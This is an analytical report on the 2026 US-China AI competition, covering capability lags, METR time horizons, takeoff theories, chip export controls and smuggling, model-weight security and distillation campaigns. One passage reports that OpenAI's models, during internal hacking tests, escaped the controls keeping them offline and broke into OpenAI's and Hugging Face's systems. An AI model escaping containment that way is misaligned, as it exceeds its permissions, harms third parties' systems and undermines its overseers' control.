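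Some people give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. That figure compares ratings from a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. The ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. At ratings of around 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is 40 points, and voters would choose the higher-rated model about 56 times out of 100. A model can come that close in a vote on everyday questions and still fail at the hardest tasks.

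The same article, in a Chinese state newspaper, gives two estimates from October 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Bloomberg's spring estimate was several times as large as Stanford's, so the two percentages evidently measure different things. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said China was two to three months behind and had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The earlier lag is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's record, in which the lag has never been longer than 14 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

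None of these figures covers models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Public releases therefore date American ability three and a half months too late in this case. Chinese companies may also hold models back, though there is less sign of it. American restraint could also explain part of Kimi K3's success. No American model had beaten Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index by mid-August, and scaling01 suspects that the companies had better models but were unsure whether the government would allow their release. Epoch AI's scores end in mid-August, before newer American models such as Fable 5.2 and before DeepSeek's September release.

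The better-documented estimates of 2026 suggest that released Chinese models trail released American ones by roughly five to eight months in general ability. The lag is shorter for everyday coding and longer for hacking. It is probably also longer between the best systems inside American and Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside can say by how much.

### What a few months are worth

AI is improving so quickly that a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that time horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

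If the horizon doubles every d months and a rival follows the same path m months later, the leader's horizon is always 2^(m/d) times the rival's. The table gives this ratio for four lags. The third column is for a leader whose model can do 27-hour tasks, the longest that METR found for a public model. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the figure from METR's first study of the question in 2025.

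| Lag | Leader's advantage (3.6-month doubling) | Rival's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours | Leader's advantage (7-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 7 hours | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 16 minutes | 11 times |

On these numbers, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would differ in kind from today's. A rival whose models can do a day's work can compete with one whose models can do three or four days' work, but a rival whose models are limited to 16-minute tasks cannot. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the older rate of progress, a two-year lead would be worth about as much as a one-year lead is now.

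The formula also assumes that the rival's lag is the same on METR's tasks as on an index like Epoch AI's, but the cyber tests show how much lags differ between fields. Progress could be slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A model with twice the time horizon also isn't necessarily twice as useful. Someone with a weaker model can often finish a 20-hour job by dividing it into pieces and checking each one, though this takes extra labour. Other tasks have no value unless they are completed. An attacker gains nothing by getting nine-tenths of the way into a computer, so a modest shortfall can leave a country with no usable ability to carry out such attacks.

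The comparison also leaves out quantity. A state with a slightly worse model and ten times the chips can run many more copies of it, although the United States currently has far more computing power. Even if the ratio between the two sides stays constant, the leader's advantage in any particular capability is temporary. With a seven-month lag, the rival can do in July whatever the leader could do in December. The leader gains a lasting benefit only if it uses those months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as repairing its own software.

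### Could the leader pull away for good?

Some people think the leader could do far more than that. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) proposed that whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how its lead over the next competitor compares with the length of the takeoff, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks, a country with a six-month lead will finish before anyone else begins. Many countries would go through a takeoff lasting decades at the same time, and none would be likely to dominate. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff took some months or a few years. A lead of five to eight months would therefore be decisive only if the takeoff were very fast.

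Even a long lead in a powerful weapon may not let a country dominate others. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and did not use it to dominate the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had little desire for another war. Bostrom answers that human governments hesitate, disagree and worry about the consequences, and that a superintelligent system might not. This argument is convincing for an AI that pursues its own aims, but less so for one that carries out the wishes of a hesitant government.

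A takeoff could be fast if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Each improvement would then make the next one easier to find, but the easy discoveries would also run out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, describe when the first effect is stronger. Let S be the quality of AI software, and let C be all the research effort spent on it so far. Suppose S grows in proportion to C^r, where r measures how strongly software quality responds to research effort. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, new effort arrives in proportion to S, so C grows at a rate proportional to C^r. If r is 1, S doubles at a steady pace. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is less than 1, each takes longer. Eth and Davidson think past progress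 in software is consistent with an r above 1. The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million artificial researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

Davidson (2025) applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* If two countries grow at the same steady rate and one is six months ahead, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. But if growth speeds up, the ratio rises. A six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times the follower's output when output doubles every year, four times when it doubles every three months, and 64 times when it doubles every month. One country could in principle come to produce almost all of the world's output without conquering any other country.

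This cannot go on forever, because factories need land, energy and minerals. When the leader's growth slows, a follower six months behind on the same path soon closes most of the distance, unless the leader has used those months to secure resources that the follower needs. The argument also depends on the follower being unable to copy what the leader has learned, and so far Chinese companies have been good at copying.

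There is some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's doubling time has halved since its first study, as one would expect from such feedback. But companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff, so the figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers have said that their models are speeding up their research. If so, the follower benefits as well. Kimi K3 was among the best models in the world at writing efficient code for AI chips, which reduces the computing power that experiments need.

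There is also no sign yet that the United States is steadily pulling away. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was 3 points behind the best American one in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. The gap grew to about 9 points that December and 11 in late April 2026, then fell to 5 with Kimi K3. Each score is uncertain by two or three points either way. AI may not yet do enough of the research for the feedback effect to appear, but in that case the feedback argument rests on a forecast.

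### Does the inventor or the adopter win?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a rival account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or the computer, changes the balance of power only when it spreads through a whole economy. That takes decades, because firms have to reorganise and thousands of ordinary engineers have to learn how to fit the technology to each industry. So the country that benefits most is the one that is good at training those engineers, which may not be the country that made the discovery.

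Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and became the strongest economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of chip, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding gives a similar account of machinery and mechanics in Britain's industrial revolution.

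If AI follows this pattern, a lead of several months in the best model hardly matters. Cheap models that are good enough could matter a great deal, and Chinese companies sell them. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tasks. By October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, according to China Daily. But Ding's theory is about which country puts a technology to work, so an American factory that runs on a Chinese model strengthens the American economy. China may also find it difficult to adopt AI. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often use incompatible software, so developers have to spend time adapting their models to each chip.

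Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a related conclusion by looking at the present rather than at history. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which it changes the world. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, without assuming that superintelligence follows. One reason for their caution is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap matters for the feedback argument because AI research involves both kinds of task. AI is already very good at making programs run faster, which is easy to check. It is much harder to check a decision about which line of research will produce results in two years, and if AI stays weak at such decisions, humans will continue to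 slow the process.

Ding has only three cases, though, and they concern economic strength over several decades. Hacking doesn't require trained engineers across a whole country. About fifty organisations were enough for Project Glasswing, and an intelligence agency could run a similar search in secret with a few dozen people. AI may also be easier to adopt than electricity was, because a capable system can do some of the adapting itself, whereas factories in 1900 had to work out for themselves how to rearrange their machines around electric motors.

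### What would settle the argument

The two theories lead to different predictions, some of which can be tested within a few years. If feedback is taking over, doubling times should keep getting shorter even when companies are not adding chips or researchers much faster than before. The gap in scores between American and Chinese models should also widen, even if the lag in months stays the same. AI should get better at choosing research questions, not only at carrying out experiments. It would count against the feedback theory if progress slowed whenever chips were scarce, or if a Chinese company with less computing power kept matching each American advance about half a year later.

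Ding's theory predicts that countries with equal access to good models will do very differently, depending on how many firms and offices learn to use them. If the theory is right, output per worker would grow faster in a country that widely adopted foreign or second-best models than in one that had better models but adopted them slowly. It would be evidence against the theory if the laboratory with the best model could sell finished work, such as drug designs or complete software products, and take business from established companies before they had time to adopt AI.

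Both could be right about different things. For now, the evidence suggests that a lead of a few months is valuable in hacking and in defending against it, but that the wider economy moves too slowly for those months to make much difference. To know whether this is changing, a government would have to look inside the companies, because any runaway progress would appear first in their unreleased models.

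## Do controls on chips hold rivals back?

The United States tries to preserve its AI lead over China mainly by restricting China's access to chips. It has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have since kept releasing models only months behind the American ones. Both supporters and critics of the policy cite that record.

### Why chips are the usual target

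An AI chip is a physical object that very few companies can make, whereas researchers can pass on methods in conversation and a thief can copy a file of weights. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more than $100 million, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

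AI companies also need more chips every year. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and that training a model could take millions by 2030. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reports that the compute used to train a frontier model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Companies need chips to serve customers too, so a company that is short of them has to choose between training its next model and running its current one. McGuire also considers chips the only clear American advantage, since China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and electricity.

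### The rules since 2022

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling an EUV chipmaking machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar controls on equipment. Nvidia designed a slower chip for China that stayed within the limits. After the administration tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed another, the H20.

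The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended licensing to the whole world. It put 18 close allies in the least restricted tier and capped shipments to most other countries. Turkel objected in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that the rule would drive countries with no history of smuggling to buy from Huawei. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

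The Trump administration has changed direction several times on sales to China itself. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In December President Trump agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department's BIS began considering licences case by case. The think tank IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow up to a million chips.

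BIS came close to that number within months. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent was allowed 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as companies with alleged military backing. Few of the chips seem to have arrived. The entries in the licence records read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

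Beijing was part of the reason, because it requires its own import licences. The first deliveries under those licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

The latest change concerns rented chips. BIS had not treated cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could legally rent the same one in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by regulating the chips rather than the service. Anyone who exports or transfers a controlled chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more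 than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would need to train a frontier model.

The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of several buildings. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to American-owned buyers, because BIS fears that chips sent there will end up in China. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may well challenge them.

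Two bills in Congress address the same problem. The Remote Access Security Act would bring cloud access under export law, as Wise explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have some way of confirming their location. Existing controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip after its sale but provide no way to do so, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Such checks are close to impossible inside China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* notes that a buyer there can move a chip or let somebody else use it without the American exporter knowing.

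### How much computing power China can make

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its Ascend chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, and projects that this will reach 141,000 by early 2028. The current figure is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site.

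National production looks even more lopsided than the single site, which could be unrepresentative. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the chip performance in its published plans, and found that Huawei would produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures are McGuire's generous case for Huawei, which assumes that it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, though Anthropic quotes them as a plain forecast. With half as many chips, Huawei would produce only 1 percent of Nvidia's total by 2027. The comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

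Huawei has trouble with both the quantity and the quality of its chips. SMIC cannot buy the best tools, so it makes them by a process that Nvidia last used in 2020. Under Huawei's own plans, its new chips for 2026 would have less processing power than the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. A newer estimate by Epoch AI gives Nvidia 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying these two ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. Those shares are lower than McGuire's estimate, but they show Huawei slowly catching up rather than falling further behind.

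Some Chinese developers nevertheless run their models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run several popular models and that developers are beginning to train on them too, as Meituan did with LongCat 2.0. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on a chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 rules. By May 2026, American officials and news organisations were reporting that it had trained its latest model on banned chips.

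### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent probability that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and eight times the capacity of Horinger. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

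They arrived at this figure in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and got 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and got 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. The detection rate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the researchers consider anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

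Half of the alleged total comes from one case. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a front company, which bought $2.5 billion worth. People often mistake that figure for the value of what China received. Prosecutors specifically say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and they allege that the company also sent most of the rest there.

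More recent figures are higher. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. For comparison, Horinger's chips and other computing equipment draw 0.17 gigawatts.

Huawei obtained even some of its own chips by evading the controls. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Ascend processors in 2023 and 2024 after a shell company placed the orders illegally. Counts of "Chinese" chips from those years may therefore include many made in Taiwan.

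None of these figures covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and Anthropic cites this as a reason to tighten the law. The November rule targets this business. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, and thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them overseas. It is too early to know the rule's effect, because most operators have until February to comply. A customer can also defeat the rule by hiding behind a shell company, because it depends on what the supplier knows.

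Because so much computing power is hidden, nobody knows how much China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total only to within a factor of ten, and says that without a better number, any verdict on the controls rests on guesswork.

### Would China be closer without the controls?

Supporters of the controls can quote executives at the Chinese companies the controls are meant to hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek again named computing power as a constraint in a technical paper of December 2025, and Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business has said that the shortage could slow the adoption of AI in China. Although executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product or to get government help, Liang's statement is fairly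 good evidence because it publicly contradicts Chinese officials and state media, who often say that the controls are futile.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening restrictions created no lasting lead over China and that the gap narrowed. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser think scarcity forced Chinese companies to build cheap, efficient models that customers everywhere now prefer.

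Both sides can be right about the facts they cite, because a gap can narrow under the controls and still be wider than it would have been without them. They disagree about what would have happened if China could have bought any chip it liked after 2022, which nobody can observe.

In July 2025, AI Frontiers assessed how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls, and found that they had affected chipmaking most. SMIC would have received its first EUV tool in 2019 and probably many more, and would by then have been the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Instead, Huawei was on course to make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had legally imported around a million Nvidia chips the year before. The controls had also kept Chinese companies from building data centres abroad. But they had "not really" limited the quality of Chinese models, which scored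 close to American ones on standard tests. This is careful reasoning about a hypothetical, not a measurement, and the conclusion about model quality relies on the kind of test on which Chinese models do best.

The same article suggests that a shortage of chips hurts more once a model is finished. DeepSeek had to restrict access to R1 after its release, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. But news reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in badly run data centres belonging to state companies. So part of the shortage may have been a failure to get chips to the people who could use them.

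In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether the controls changed what Chinese developers do. They counted how often people copied language-model projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. On average, each project gained 0.143 copies a week from users the researchers assigned to China, compared with 0.012 from users assigned to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also published relatively more on how to use less computing power.

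This fits the claim that scarcity pushed China towards efficiency and open models, but the evidence is weak. Jin and colleagues inferred a user's country from the time of day, and if they used GitHub's default time zone, activity during most of Europe's working day would count as Chinese. DeepSeek also released V3 in the weeks after the last announcement, in December 2024, and that would have drawn people to such projects anyway. The researchers describe their result as an association and do not estimate how far behind Chinese models would otherwise be.

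No study has measured how much chip controls hold rivals back, but a rough calculation suggests they could explain nearly all of the American lead in general ability. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If China had held a similar share of the world's AI computing power, it would have had more than twice as much as it did. The compute used to train frontier models grows 4.2-fold a year, so having less than half as much means reaching a given size of training run about seven or eight months later, which is about as long as the American lead.

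The controls could also explain much less of China's loss of market share. American companies have increased their spending so fast that China would probably have lost share without them. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers lack money as well as chips: Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. McGuire thinks the low spending results from the controls, since a company that cannot buy chips has little reason to build data centres. The calculation also leaves out rented chips, and assumes that Chinese engineers would have worked just as hard at efficiency if they had had plenty of chips.

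The disagreement probably rests mainly on that assumption. In reply to the efficiency argument, Anthropic says that better methods multiply the value of chips rather than replace them, and that researchers need chips to find such methods. This is persuasive about a developer's own experiments, but less so about methods that a Chinese company can read in a paper or copy from an American model. On balance, the controls have very probably held back China's chip industry and its capacity to run AI on a large scale. They have probably delayed its best models too, though the delay could be anything from a few weeks to most of a year.

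### The case for selling

Nvidia wants to sell to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that these sales make America safer. Programmers use Nvidia's own software, CUDA, to write for its chips, and moving a large project to another company's chips is slow and expensive. As long as Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to switch, and Huawei doesn't get their money or the bug reports that would help it improve. Sales to China also pay for research on the next American chip. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* gives the argument some support. It describes how China responded to the restrictions with an all-out drive to end its dependence on foreign suppliers.

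Another CSIS report, summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), objects that this argument treats Chinese strategy as mainly a reaction to American decisions. If Washington let China buy nuclear submarines, the report says, China would buy them, copy them as fast as it could and give the technology to its own shipyards. The dates support this objection, since China adopted its Made in China 2025 strategy and set up its national chip fund years before the 2022 controls. Beijing also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, and later discouraged purchases of the H200. McGuire sees the H20 restrictions as a bargaining ploy to get better chips. Whatever the motive, a government that restricts its companies' purchases of American chips does not intend to let them become dependent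 on those chips.

Nvidia has an obvious financial stake here. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025 left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Huang may still be right about software, because software habits do last for years.

China still depends on American chips for much of its training, in large part because of the controls on chipmaking tools. AI Frontiers argues that Huawei might have met Chinese demand by itself if SMIC had been able to buy those tools. Washington can therefore sell China some chips while still withholding the means of making them, which is roughly what it does now. But if the 879,000 approved chips all arrive and are all about as fast as the H200, they would increase the computing power China had at the end of 2025 by nearly half. The sales would let Washington threaten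 to stop selling, but each threat would give Beijing another reason to finish building its own chips.

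## Can the models themselves be kept from rivals?

Chip controls make it harder for a rival to build a frontier model, but a rival can also take what American companies have already built. It can steal a model's weights or the methods behind them, train its own model on the answers that customers receive, or download whatever a developer has published. Any of these lets it skip some of the computing that chip controls make expensive.

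### Five levels of security against theft

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from RAND's 2024 study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from hacking to bribery. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each group:

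1. Level 1 keeps out amateurs.
2. Level 2 keeps out professional criminals who look for easy victims and put only moderate effort into each.
3. Level 3 keeps out organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees.
4. Level 4 keeps out the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
5. Level 5 could plausibly keep out the most capable of those agencies even when the target is their top priority.

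The levels rest on the judgement of RAND's experts, who largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed more about what states can do. Many of those who worked on national security said that most of the largest state operations never become public. The scale is therefore least certain at levels 4 and 5, the levels that matter for keeping a model from China.

Companies do not publish their security level, as the speaker points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI. The 2026 evidence is indirect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose July study adapts the same scale to protecting methods, suggest that most frontier developers may already meet the bottom two levels and could probably start on the third now. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, and could require isolated buildings with shielding against electronic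 eavesdropping, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies may need government help with some of this. Detailed requirements for a level 5 AI data centre are also new, since the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* dates from May 2026.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI companies are still far from able to keep their models from rivals. During internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026). The models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an accident and nobody stole any weights, but a company that cannot contain its own model during a test would probably struggle against a hostile state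 with a similar model and more patience.

A company also has less reason than the country to want level 5 security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, to see how a government might change this. They concluded that standards set by Congress and enforced by a regulator offer the best chance of protection against states, at the highest cost to companies. A government could instead make good security a condition of selling to federal agencies, but this would cover only the companies that want the contracts. The researchers expected less from certification by the industry, and least from leaving each company to decide.

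### Unreleased models and research secrets

Rivals have especially strong reason to steal an unreleased model, since they cannot use or distil it through a customer account. They would also get the newest abilities before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview more than a month before Project Glasswing gave it to the organisations that maintain important software. A state that stole the model in March 2026 could have begun searching for flaws before most defenders had started.

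An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, adds that some internal models help with AI research, so a stolen copy could also help the thief build its next model faster. It also raises the possibility that Chinese hackers will know more about these systems than American officials do. An unreleased model should be easier to protect in one respect. RAND points out that companies cannot fully isolate a model that customers need to reach online at all hours, and an unreleased model has no customers. But the company's own researchers want to use it every day, so many people and computers still have access.

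Stolen methods could be worth as much as stolen weights, because they get more out of every chip the thief has. Until 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. If that rate still holds, obtaining methods seven months ahead of its own would help a developer as much as having 1.8 times as many chips. This would make up for most of the chip shortage that American controls have probably caused in China. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories are as far behind in methods as in finished models, but they have invented and published many good methods themselves.

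Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to obtain them, and their experts thought that approaches targeting people rather than computers were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This slows research, because researchers learn a great deal from hearing about one another's work. A company could sensibly decide to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2.

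Few thefts have been documented. According to The Cipher Brief, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and saw details of how the company designs its AI, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Both cases involved know-how rather than model weights. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a language model from Meta that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. People with authorized access to those models seem to have passed the files on.

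None of these cases shows a foreign state taking the weights of a frontier model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the most skilled intruders usually go undetected for years, and an intelligence agency with a stolen model would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### What distillation takes

A company that distils a rival's model uses that model's answers to train its own "student" model, without access to the rival's model file. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for these answers: providing new examples to imitate, showing reasoning step by step, cleaning up existing training data, and grading the student's own attempts.

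In distillation, the student model gains skill at the kinds of task its developer asked the teacher model about. The developer doesn't get the teacher's weights or the methods that produced them, and still needs chips, a decent model to start from and a working training process. The teacher's safeguards often don't carry over. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of the teacher's ability with weaker limits on its use.

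Distillation is a legitimate technique that developers routinely use to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission, through accounts opened under false pretences.

The first detailed accusations came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them and Moonshot 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, made about 150,000, or less than 1 percent. Most of the requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

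Anthropic had a commercial interest in publishing this, but it gave specific reasons for its attributions, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its competitors reported similar activity in the same month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get round its access restrictions and collect its models' answers. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model but did not name the culprit.

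The White House took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. China's foreign ministry called the charge "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*.

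The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning issued in September by the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies believe that the campaigns began by late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew of them. They also call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, which is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's.

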